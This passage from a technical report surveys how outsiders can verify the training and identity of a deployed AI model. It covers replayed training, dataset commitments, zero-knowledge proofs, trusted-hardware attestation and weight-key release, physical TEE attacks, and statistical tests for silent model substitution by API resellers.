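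A verifier could also remove the noise. *Verde* (2025) introduces versions of common operations that give identical bits on different hardware, including all those that the Llama family of language models needs. At least two servers run the same training, and if their results differ, a protocol identifies which one is wrong. The trainers only have to store and hash checkpoints and rerun small segments. A forgery would have to match exactly, because there is no tolerance left to exploit. The whole procedure costs at least twice as much as the training alone, though less than ten times as much, which is a lot to add to an already expensive run.

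### Committing to the data

Choi and colleagues block data forging in another way, by making the run depend on its dataset from the start. The trainer hashes every example and derives a random seed from the result:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_n)\,\|\,r\big)$$

$H$ is a hash function, and $r$ is a short random number that lets the developer try several runs on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer later removes one invoice from the declared dataset, the seed and the entire order change. The old checkpoints no longer match the new order, and the developer would have to train again.

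The method only works if the trainer knows all the data in advance, or at least receives it in large blocks. It therefore does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces much of its own data during training. That is a serious gap for agents, since developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to use tools.

Choi and colleagues suggest building the seed from a Merkle tree, so that the trainer can reveal part of the dataset and keep the rest private. The trainer publishes the tree's root. If the trainer splits the dataset into $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) shards, the tree has 20 levels below the root.

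To prove that a shard is in the dataset, the trainer supplies the shard's position and the neighbouring digest at each level. The verifier hashes the shard, joins the result to the first neighbour, hashes the pair, and repeats this up to the top. If the final digest equals the published root, the shard was part of the commitment. With SHA-256, each digest has 32 bytes, so the proof takes $20 \times 32 = 640$ bytes, however large the shards are. Doubling the number of shards adds only 32 bytes.

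The same technique can reduce the storage needed. *SciCheck* (2026) commits each epoch's checkpoints to a ledger as one Merkle root and keeps only the segments that the verifier later draws for checking.

Proving that a shard is absent is harder, because a missing shard has no path to show. The trainer could sort the shards by digest and reveal the two neighbouring digests that the missing one would fall between. That takes two paths, or 1,280 bytes, but the verifier also needs assurance that the whole tree is sorted. The proof would also cover only one exact string of bytes. An invoice with an extra space has a different digest, and an invoice stored in a shard with a thousand others has no digest of its own in the tree. The accounting firm would have to search the data itself. Even if its invoices are absent from the committed dataset, the developer may have trained on them separately.

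Like a signature, a commitment contains no information about the quality or legal status of the data. Books3 and a dataset with harmful examples planted by an attacker would both produce valid roots. But the commitment does prevent the developer from swapping the dataset undetected after someone complains.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replay requires the trainer to show the verifier the weights and the data, which a commercial developer may refuse to do. A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer keep both secret. The trainer commits to the weights and the dataset, turns each training step into a large system of equations over whole numbers, and proves that the secret values satisfy them. The verifier checks a short proof without repeating the training or allowing for rounding noise. This comes closest to proving the claim in the strict sense, but it takes an enormous amount of computation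 because the equations have to cover the model's predictions, the gradient calculation and the weight update for every step.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare four earlier systems. Three prove training itself. Confidential-DPproof proves that training met a stated privacy guarantee.

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | about 1,000 | 600 s | 350 MB |
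| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 (images) | 3.5 million | 328 s per training step | 9 kB |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 (images) | 10.1 million | 882 s per training step | 1.63 MB |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours | none, as the verifier stays online |

Kaizen's model is the largest in this comparison, which may be incomplete because *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) also cites a zero-knowledge system for fine-tuning language models. At Kaizen's rate of 882 seconds per step, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run one after another would take 184 days. This estimate does not account for GPT-2 having 12 times as many parameters as Kaizen's model.

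Liang and colleagues handle much larger models by proving a model's score on a test instead. The auditor first chooses a measure, such as average loss, and the trainer then commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after this commitment, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then proves what the committed weights score on those texts. Because the proof covers one evaluation, the computation it needs does not depend on how long training took.

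For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and texts of 512 tokens, the reported proving times are 41 to 59 seconds, with proofs of 17 to 20 MiB and verification in under half a second. For 13 billion parameters, the reported proving time is 131 seconds. These figures are sums of separate benchmarks for each type of operation, run on synthetic numbers, and not timings of complete proofs for real models. At some sizes, the figures are also partly interpolated.

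An accepted proof does not show which code or data produced the weights, despite the "proof of training" in the paper's title. Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee of provenance. It can still provide a clue, since a suspiciously low loss on one of the accounting firm's invoices may mean that the model memorised that invoice during training. A normal loss would not rule out that the developer trained on the invoice, because models do not memorise all their training data. Proofs of training may also need protection against data forging. For zero-knowledge proofs that a model has "unlearned" a record, *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known forging methods.

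### Training inside trusted hardware

In the third approach, the trainer runs the training in a TEE, and the hardware signs digests of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Nobody has to repeat the training, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the measured software.

*Laminator* (2024) describes a prototype that uses Intel's SGX, a TEE for individual programs. Software inside the TEE carries out an operation, such as training a classifier, and measures its inputs and outputs. The verifier receives the signed results with certificates, including the hardware manufacturer's. After using the certificates to check the results, it combines the results into "property cards", which resemble model cards with verified entries. All computation must stay on the processor, inside the TEE, so the design is unsuitable for large language models that need GPUs and huge datasets.

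Intel's framework *Atlas* (2025) links the stages of a model's life, from data preparation to deployment. Each stage produces an attestation that contains digests of the attestations for its inputs. A verifier can follow this chain from the finished model back to the data and detect a broken link between a fine-tuned model and its parent. But according to Chantasantitam and colleagues, the design leaves GPU computation outside the trusted part of the system. It also hashes whole files, so an attacker who controls the disk could change a dataset after it is hashed and before the training program reads it.

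Chantasantitam and colleagues address both problems by combining Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU that can attest to its own configuration. Their software hashes each record of a large dataset at the moment it reads it from the disk. Training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. They therefore use a multiset hash, which for one pass through the data is

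$$\mathrm{MSH}(D) = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

where $q$ is a large prime, $d_i$ is a record and $i$ is its position in the dataset. The order of multiplication makes no difference to the product, so every complete pass gives the same digest. Because each record is hashed together with its position, an attacker who swaps two records on the disk still changes the result.

In their tests, training GPT-2 took 425 minutes with hashing from the disk and 401 without it, an overhead of 5.9%. When the dataset fitted in protected memory, the overhead was 0.014%. They also fine-tuned three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters by training only a small set of added weights, and the overhead was at most 2.3%. The relative overhead is larger for quick operations, because hashing a record takes about 2.4 milliseconds whatever the program does with it. Preparing a dataset, for example, took 60%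 longer with hashing from the disk. The runs with and without hashing were both inside TDX, so these figures exclude the overhead of TDX itself.

The system can also attest quantisation, which added about 5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This could solve much of the problem Liu and Tsai found with quantised copies, because a verifier with a signed report linking the copy to its source weights would no longer need to rebuild the file bit for bit.

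The evidence is only as reliable as the hardware's protection, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels (such as leaks through timing or power use). This exclusion is significant when the developer under suspicion owns the machine. The verifier also has to know what the measured code does. If an approved training program downloads further data without measuring it, the signed dataset digest will be correct but will not cover that data.

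### Which method could a frontier developer use?

None of these experiments comes close to proving the full claim for a current frontier model. The zero-knowledge proofs of training in Liang and colleagues' comparison only cover models of up to about 10 million parameters, and the number of steps in a large training run would make a proof hard even with a much faster system.

Trusted hardware is practical for smaller jobs. If the invoice company fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters on one suitable GPU, it could get a signed report with little overhead. Frontier pretraining runs on thousands of GPUs, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. Combining reports from thousands of machines, some of which may be compromised, is probably a harder problem than hashing. At the speed measured in their paper, one worker would need about 28 days to hash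 a trillion tokens in records of 1,024 tokens, and many workers could share the job.

Replay is the best remaining candidate for frontier pretraining. It needs no special hardware in the training cluster, it uses checkpoints that developers already save, and the verifier can choose how much to spend. The verifier would still need access to the weights and data, and a cluster that can rerun a segment of training. The developer has to fix the seed before training begins, so this protection is unavailable for existing models. Replay could give an outsider good evidence that a developer used most of the data it declared for pretraining. It could not show the accounting firm that a few hundred of its invoices were left out of the training data, and it does not cover the reinforcement learning that often follows pretraining.

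## How does trusted hardware show which model is running?

Even if the developer could prove how it trained the invoice agent's model, the bank would not know whether the company's server was running that model. A TEE can help establish this. For a language model, the TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine, such as one built with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and isolates it even from the hypervisor, the cloud provider's software that runs the virtual machines. Language models do most of their computing on GPUs, so those need protection too. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode for this.

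### An attested launch

Suppose the invoice company rents a confidential virtual machine with one such GPU. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the first software the hypervisor loads into it, normally the firmware. This hash is the launch measurement. The machine then measures the later boot stages, and Linux measures each program it loads, as on a PC with a TPM.

One of these programs is the serving software, which loads the weights and runs the model. It generates a key pair for encrypted connections inside the virtual machine, so that the secret key stays in protected memory. The verifier sends a nonce $n$, and the serving software can hash it together with the public key $k$:

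$$r = H(k \,\|\, n)$$

It then requests a report that includes $r$ from the processor. The processor adds the launch measurement, the firmware version and whether debugging is off, and signs everything with the chip's own key. Debugging access could let the host look inside the machine, and old firmware may have known flaws. Spina and colleagues' draft framework, which the US non-profit MITRE published in May 2026, requires a minimum firmware version so that the operator can't go back to a vulnerable one.

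This report does not cover the GPU, which has its own signing key and produces its own report. It contains the GPU's model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether confidential mode is on. Someone could still combine a good processor report from one computer with a good GPU report from another. To prevent this, the framework requires the GPU's nonce $g$ to be a fixed function of the same inputs:

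$$g = f(k, n)$$

The verifier knows $k$ and $n$, so it can recompute $r$ and $g$. If they match the values in the reports, both reports were produced for the same challenge and contain a commitment to the same key. A server with eight GPUs has to produce eight GPU reports, and the whole server fails verification if any report does. MITRE presents these GPU rules as guidance because the designs differ between vendors and are still changing.

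The bank also has to check that the public key in the reports matches the one on its own connection. Otherwise, the company could run an altered agent on an ordinary server and forward the bank's challenge to a genuine confidential machine that runs the approved agent. The reports would have valid signatures and a fresh nonce, but they would be tied to the genuine machine's public key. The altered server doesn't have the matching secret key, so it would have to use a different key for its encrypted connection to the bank, and the comparison would reveal the relay.

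Many companies put a load balancer or web firewall in front of their servers that decrypts incoming traffic and encrypts it again. The bank then sees the intermediary's key, which isn't in either report. Spina and colleagues write that this problem affects most real deployments. The company can avoid it with a load balancer that forwards traffic without decrypting it. Or the bank and the virtual machine can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first and use that channel's key in the reports. Some production systems already do this, but there is no standard for it.

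The evidence can also become outdated. TLS, the protocol behind most encrypted connections, lets a client resume an earlier session, and a bank that does so relies on the earlier reports. The framework suggests disabling this feature, limiting how long a session can be resumed, or asking for the current status first. After a restart, the verifier must discard its earlier verdict and repeat the whole procedure.

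### Checking the weights

The steps so far establish which hardware and software are running, but not which weights the software has loaded. Linux can hash an ordinary program before running it without a noticeable delay, but weight files can exceed 100 GB, and hashing 100 GB at one gigabyte per second would take 100 seconds at every start. Spina and colleagues therefore treat weights as data and check them with authenticated encryption while the server decrypts them.

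Authenticated encryption turns the weights $P$ into a ciphertext $C$ and a short tag $T$:

$$(C, T) = \mathrm{Enc}_K(N, P)$$

$K$ is a secret key, and $N$ is a number used only once with that key. The tag depends on the key and on every bit of the ciphertext. During decryption, the server recomputes the tag and rejects the file if the result differs from $T$. The check adds little time because the server has to read and decrypt the file anyway.

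Spina and colleagues describe this as equivalent to hashing. That holds against an attacker who doesn't have the key $K$, such as a cloud employee who swaps the file on the disk. But anyone who has $K$ can encrypt a different model and get a valid tag. If the invoice company encrypted the weights itself, the tag would only show that the file is the one the company chose. The framework also recommends recording a digest as evidence, which the bank's verifier can compare with a reference value.

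This digest covers the encrypted files, while the publisher's signed manifest lists digests of the files as released, so the digests will not match even if the model is the right one. Encrypting the same weights again with a new key would change the framework's digest but not the manifest. The framework lists the publisher's signature as a separate control, so something has to link the digest of the encrypted files to the signed manifest.

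Whoever encrypts the weights can first check each file against the manifest, and then sign a statement that pairs the manifest's digest with the encrypted file's digest. The bank has to trust this person, unless the encryption also took place in a TEE. Alternatively, the serving software can hash the weights as it decrypts them and stop if a digest is missing from the manifest. This adds back the time needed for hashing, but the hashing can run while the weights are loading instead of delaying the boot. The bank's verifier then relies on the measurement of the serving software, because only software that contains this check has the approved digest. If the company runs a quantised copy, the manifest has to come from the maker of the copy.

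The agent's rules are easier to measure because a policy file or system prompt is small enough for Linux to hash as it loads. Spina and colleagues recommend keeping such rules in separate files instead of writing them into the program, so that each has its own digest. The agent's code can be harder to measure. A lot of AI software is written in Python, which can load or generate code while it runs, and the hashes may not cover that code.

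Having the right weights in memory does not guarantee that every answer comes from them, because a server could also hold a cheaper model and send most requests to it. Sharif, in an individual draft submitted to the IETF, cites providers switching models without disclosure as one reason for a new standard. Under the draft's scheme, each output is signed with a key tied to a specific deployed model. The verifier still needs a measurement of the software that controls the key, because the signature is only as trustworthy as that software.

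### Releasing the key only to approved software

A developer may let the invoice company run the model on the company's own infrastructure but not want it to copy the weights. The developer can deliver the weights encrypted and release the key needed to use them only after checking the server. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has published an open format for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes it as a developer preview.

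In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, OPAQUE executive Imran Siddique describes a manifest that identifies the model's weights, lists the accepted measurements of the serving software and states what hardware evidence the server must provide. The model's developer and a custodian both sign the manifest. The custodian runs the key broker, the service that holds the key.

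A launch then proceeds as follows:

1. The serving software starts in its confidential virtual machine and asks the broker for a single-use challenge.
2. It creates a temporary key pair and obtains a processor report that covers the challenge, its own measurement and the temporary public key. If the manifest requires GPU evidence, it obtains that too.
3. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures, the freshness of the reports and whether anyone has revoked the keys behind them. It also looks for the measurement in the manifest's list.
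4. If everything is in order, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it to the server.

A server that forwards another machine's reports gets a key it cannot decrypt. The broker also has to know in advance which manifest applies. If it accepted any manifest with valid signatures, the company could write and sign one that lists its own altered software.

Siddique tried the check with the public example program. The broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one because it was not on the accepted list. The program uses invented evidence and a placeholder key, so the trial only tested the broker's logic. The format's 91 public tests have the same limit, and they do not verify GPU signatures. Help Net Security reports OPAQUE's claim that it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential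 servers in two commercial clouds.

Software updates are awkward under this scheme. A security patch changes the serving software's measurement, so each time the invoice company wants to install one, two other organisations, the developer and the custodian, must approve a manifest that includes the patched version before the broker will accept it. Haldar and colleagues made much the same complaint about lists of approved programs in 2004. The list is shorter here because it covers only one serving system, not every program on a customer's PC.

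The server also has to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If the authorisation lapses, the server must stop serving the model and erase the key. This lets the developer end the company's access, but only if the serving software does both, because by then the weights are already decrypted in memory and cutting off the key does not remove them. The Agentic AI Foundation article warns that marking the authorisation as expired in a Python program doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. The server also needs a reliable clock, since an operator who could turn it back might keep using an expired authorisation.

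Other companies sell similar protection. Corvex (2026) announced a service in March that runs on Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs and lets the developer check the machine before releasing a decryption key. The company says the decrypted weights exist only in the GPU's protected memory.

These systems mainly protect the developer's property and are less useful to the bank. If every copy outside the developer's own servers is encrypted, any other server running the model must have passed the broker's check or be using stolen weights. This reasoning fails for an open model, because anyone can download it without a key. The reasoning also does not show that the invoice agent uses the protected model. The company could obtain the key, load the weights and connect the agent to a different model. The bank still needs reports tied to its own connection, from software it knows will serve only the approved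 model.

### Whom the bank has to trust

The bank can't inspect the chip, so it has to trust whoever vouches for the chip's signature. Spina and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trust anchor by the organisations that stand between the chip and the bank:

| Trust anchor | How the bank's verifier checks the report | Whom it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Type A, silicon-rooted | It follows the certificates up to the chip maker's public root | The chip maker as manufacturer |
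| Type B, provider-mediated | It relies on a cloud provider's credential or on a service that checks the report and typically returns a signed token | The chip maker and the cloud provider |
| Type C, vendor-service-mediated | It accepts a certificate or token from an online service run by the chip maker | The chip maker as manufacturer and as operator of the service |

A single server can have more than one type of anchor. Spina and colleagues give the example of an AI deployment with a Type A anchor for its processor and a Type C anchor for its GPU. They expect that an outsider who did not choose the cloud provider will usually accept only Type A. The bank is such an outsider, so with the default setting it would reject the GPU's evidence in this example. The framework also permits the bank's verifier to check the GPU's certificates directly, which might avoid the rejection.

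Spina and colleagues do not rank the three types, and the invoice case supports that decision. The bank is worried about the invoice company, and a large cloud provider has little reason to lie about which model one of its customers runs. The bank may therefore be quite happy to rely on a chain that includes the provider, even though engineers designed confidential computing largely to protect customers from their cloud provider. Type B would be much weaker if the company rented the server from its own subsidiary.

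Whichever type it accepts, the bank also has to know what the measured software does. If approved software has a function for exporting customer data, that function will still work inside a TEE. An independent reviewer could read the code, build it and confirm that the result has the approved measurement. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the AI company Cohere plans to publish all the serving software for its confidential service so that independent auditors can check that the software doesn't log or leak customers' data.

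### Attacks on the hardware

All of these checks depend on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEE memory: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each requires physical access to the server, because the attacker must place an interposer, a small device that captures data, between the processor and its memory. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM and WireTap work only with DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works with the DDR5 memory of current servers.

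WireTap, an attack disclosed on 30 September 2025, targeted Intel's SGX. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the researchers obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of hardware. They could then forge SGX reports that Intel's own verification library accepted. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks that rely on such reports. On the test network of one of these, Secret Network, they joined with a forged report and received a secret meant only for trusted machines.

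TEE.fail followed on 28 October, at about the same cost. Researchers from Purdue University, Georgia Tech and the company Synkhronix extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including a version of the latter with a newer defence called ciphertext hiding. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that in some cases they obtained secret attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status". *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) points out that the attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel, which is a real obstacle for a burglar but a much smaller one for an operator who already runs the machine and wants to deceive the bank.

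A stolen key defeats most of the checks described above. Using a computer with no TEE, a forger can sign any measurement, include the verifier's fresh nonce and report the latest firmware. The verifier can reject the key once it is on a revocation list, but nobody will add it until someone notices the theft. As Help Net Security explains, a valid signature can't show whether an authorised system or a thief used the key.

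The GPU's separate key does not solve the problem, because NVIDIA's design relies on the confidential virtual machine to attest to the software that uses the GPU. The GPU signs whatever nonce it receives, so the link between the two reports is only as trustworthy as the software that requested them. TEE.fail showed that an attacker with a forged processor report can run AI workloads without any TEE protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. Forged reports also undermine conditional key release, because a developer who accepts them may send the model's key to an unprotected machine, even if the approved design would have kept the weights in GPU memory. Corvex's announcement, published four and a half months after TEE.fail became public, called its protection "a certainty".

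Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, but SC Media reported that neither intended to issue mitigations. Spina and colleagues likewise exclude physical attacks from their threat model and leave them to the cloud provider's physical security. OPAQUE refers its users to the research and does not claim to have solved the problem.

Chip makers can often fix flaws that attackers exploit through software. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists several of these flaws, including CacheWarp in 2023, which it calls the first software-based attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. In February 2025, Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors check the signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor. An attacker could use it to load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP. Once a chip maker has released a fix, verifiers can reject reports from machines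 without it. Rejecting those reports does not stop TEE.fail, which worked on fully updated machines.

How much the attacks matter to the bank depends mainly on where the server is. If the invoice company rents it from a large cloud provider, the company's staff can't get into the data centre to attach anything to the memory without help from inside. But a chip maker's certificate shows only that the chip is genuine, and the company could send a forged report made with a key from some other machine. The bank would need to know that the report came from a chip in the provider's building. The provider is well placed to confirm this, which may be a reason to prefer Type B evidence. The WireTap paper similarly recommends that blockchain networks require further permission before a machine can become a trusted node.

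If the company keeps the server on its own premises, it has all the physical access it needs. OPAQUE designed the Weight Custody Manifest for this setting, where developers' customers insist on controlling the infrastructure. A signed report from such a server still protects the bank against mistakes, outdated software and remote attackers, but much less against a company willing to spend $1,000 and open up its own server to hide a change of model.

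## Can the running model be checked without trusted hardware?

Many companies use a model through a provider's API, which takes a prompt and returns text, instead of running the model themselves. If the invoice company does this, it has no weight files to hash, and a TEE around its agent software produces evidence about that software but not about the model behind the API. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, whose attested software calls GPT-5.1 over the internet. The software can confirm that it reached the genuine API, but they leave the verifier to decide whether to trust what runs behind it.

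The provider could run the model in a TEE and pass on the hardware's report. Otherwise, the company and its bank have to rely on the text of the answers, on extra data from the provider, or on a cryptographic proof.

### Evidence of silent substitution

A smaller or quantised model costs less to run, and customers can rarely tell from one answer which model wrote it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched the code of research papers for "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where they send requests. They found 17, used in 187 papers.

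They then tested eight models at three of the resellers (24 endpoints) with LLMmap, which sends crafted questions and looks for the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 endpoints, the best match was not the advertised model. At three more, the best match was the advertised model, but the fit was unusually poor. Two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 best matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

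To estimate LLMmap's error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own. The tool wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of decisions and missed substitutions in 5%, so false alarms would explain about one of the 11 mismatches. The true number may be higher, because two of the 11 matched a larger model from the advertised family, and a reseller saves nothing by swapping in a more expensive model. The tool can also miss problems. It correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet their versions answered about 37% of the questions in a medical benchmark correctly, compared with 84% for the official API. The test scores alone could not establish the cause.

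The official APIs served as the baseline in this audit, so it contains no evidence that developers switch models behind their own APIs.

### Testing the text alone

Replacing a model with a quantised copy of itself is harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% for unrelated models and about 80% for larger and smaller versions of one model. Asking the model what it is does not help either, because the answers gave only the model's family and developer, and a provider can put a false name in the system prompt.

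A more sensitive test compares many answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the API and $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the trusted copy, the auditor computes

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

where $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. When both sources run the same model, answers agree across the two groups as often as they do within each group, and the result is close to zero. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the groups many times to see how large the value can get by chance.

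Cai and colleagues set this test to a 5% false-alarm rate. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit copies less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger ones, but only when the provider used the copy for most requests. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the detection rate fell to about 5%, matching the false-alarm rate. A provider could also recognise the prompts of a public benchmark and send only those to the real model.

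Newer tests report better results. *KBF* (2026) uses questions near the limits of what a model knows. In an experiment with 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved money and rejected none of the 16 honest controls. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of providers that declared different precisions for the same model. With eight answers per decision, its scores ranged from 0.67 to 1.00, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Since each pair involved two companies, the test may have detected another difference in how they served the model.

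Honest providers also change the output when they adjust the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* flagged a small temperature change as a substitution in 8% of cases. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to avoid these false alarms by fitting one temperature to the whole batch of answers and then counting the answers that still look unusual. This method suits partial substitution, which leaves a few unusual answers among many normal ones.

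Every comparison of this kind needs a trusted reference, which for a closed model is usually the developer's own API. The invoice company could therefore detect a model change by a reseller but not by the developer, because a change behind the official API would change the reference too.

### Why recomputed answers differ

If the model is open, an auditor could run the same prompt through the API service and a trusted copy, then compare the answers word for word. Cai and colleagues tried this on 100 prompts with two models, set to always choose the highest-scoring token to eliminate random sampling. The API outputs never exactly matched the local ones.

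The cause is the same rounding that makes replayed training inexact. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, so the order of addition changes the result. GPUs usually keep running sums at higher precision, so real differences are much smaller. They depend on the chip, the software and the number of requests the server handles together.

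Most of these differences have no visible effect. But if two candidate tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one is selected, and every later token then continues a different text.

An auditor can avoid this cascade by feeding the provider's finished answer into the trusted copy and comparing the scores at each position. As with replayed training, the auditor can set a tolerance by measuring how much honest runs differ between machines. Cai and colleagues compared log probabilities, a common form of these scores, across two GPU types and two serving programs, and found small differences even in this controlled setting. A tolerance wide enough for every honest setup may also accept a carefully quantised model. The check also requires the provider to disclose the scores. In March 2025, OpenAI's API gave at most the top 20 per token and Anthropic's gave none.

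### Fingerprints and spot checks

Activation fingerprints draw on the numbers that pass between a model's layers, called activations, and so use more of the computation than the final scores do. In TOPLOC, the provider hashes features of the activations and sends the result with the answer. A verifier who has the model runs the same text through it and checks for approximate agreement. SVIP is a related method for open-source models. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that such methods work when the verifier has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed used to choose words, which customers of a closed model never have.

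A fingerprint alone also can't rule out what Song calls laundering, in which the provider writes the answer with a cheap model and then runs the advertised model over the finished text to produce genuine activations. Models process existing text much faster than they generate new text. On one server, a 32-billion-parameter model took 1.3 seconds to process 4,096 tokens, but 37 milliseconds to generate each new token, so generating 4,096 would take about two and a half minutes. To detect laundering, the verifier must also check that the advertised model would have chosen each token, given the agreed seed.

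A verifier can save work by recomputing only a sample of the model's results. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the provider first commits to the model's intermediate results in Merkle trees. A verifiable random function then picks positions that the provider could not have predicted, and verifiers recompute the results at those positions. If a result does not match, any honest verifier can start a dispute. The method therefore assumes that at least one honest party has the model and checks the results.

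*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) lets the customer check the model without holding all the weights. The provider commits to every activation, then reveals the values along one path through the network and the weights needed to recompute them. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, verification took 12.4 milliseconds, and the proof was about 3.4 MB. But each proof discloses some of the weights, and a path covers only a small part of the network, so a change to a few neurons could easily go undetected.

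### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Zero-knowledge proofs of inference follow much the same steps as those of training, but they cover only the pass from prompt to answer:

1. **Commit.** The provider encodes the weights, builds a hash tree over them and publishes the root. It does this once per model, before any requests arrive.
2. **Write the computation as constraints.** The provider runs the model and records the intermediate values. Equations link each value to the ones before it. For functions such as exponentials, each pair of input and output must appear in a fixed table.
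3. **Prove.** The provider combines all the constraints into a few checks with random numbers. It derives these numbers by hashing its earlier messages, so it cannot pick convenient ones.
4. **Verify.** The customer checks the proof against the published root, the prompt and the answer.

A simple example shows how random numbers make the third step possible. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs $X$ by weights $W$, and the provider claims that the result is $Y$. Repeating the multiplication would take as much work as the original. A verifier can instead pick a random vector $r$ and test whether

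$$Y r = X (W r)$$

This takes far less work, because it only involves multiplying matrices by vectors. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$, a wrong $Y$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. In a real proof, the verifier has neither $X$ nor $W$, so a procedure called sumcheck uses a series of random challenges to reduce a claim about the whole calculation to a few values, which the provider then proves against its commitments.

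Arithmetic modulo $p$ treats $p + 5$ as 5, so a provider could hide a wrong result by wrapping past $p$. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, which computers handle quickly, but some sums inside a language model come close to it. *Sable* therefore also proves that the values stay within limits that prevent such wrapping.

Anthropic published another system, FlashProve, in November 2026, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The figures below for these and some other systems come from Solberg, Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). Each time per token is the total proving time divided by the length of the text.

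| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 32 CPU threads | 6.5 s | not given |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | A100 GPU | 0.39 s | 183 kB for the 7-billion version |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | not given | 51 s | not given |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | H100 GPU | 9 ms | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens |
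| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 23 ms | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |

Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so FlashProve does less work than it would if the model used all of them. The zkLLM proof size comes from *Towards Verifiable AI*.

Older estimates can make the method look less practical than it is. *DiFR* (2025) repeats the TOPLOC paper's estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days for 2,000 tokens, which counts one 803-second proof per token. But according to Solberg, those 803 seconds covered a text of 2,048 tokens, and one pass over a finished text gives the model's scores at every position.

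Generating a proof still takes much more computing time than ordinary inference. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as a standard serving program. Sable takes 50 times as long as Solberg's own server for the same model and about 90 times as long as a fast 8-bit server. By contrast, Cai and colleagues found that a TEE reduced the throughput of a busy server by 3%. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so if the invoice agent made ten such calls for one payment, proving them would cost 64 cents. Verifying them would take the bank about three minutes on one processor core.

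Sable is also not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and roughly 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them, so Solberg intends it for open models and auditors. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Its context limit of 1,024 tokens would be too short for many invoices and their related emails.

### The integer model and the real one

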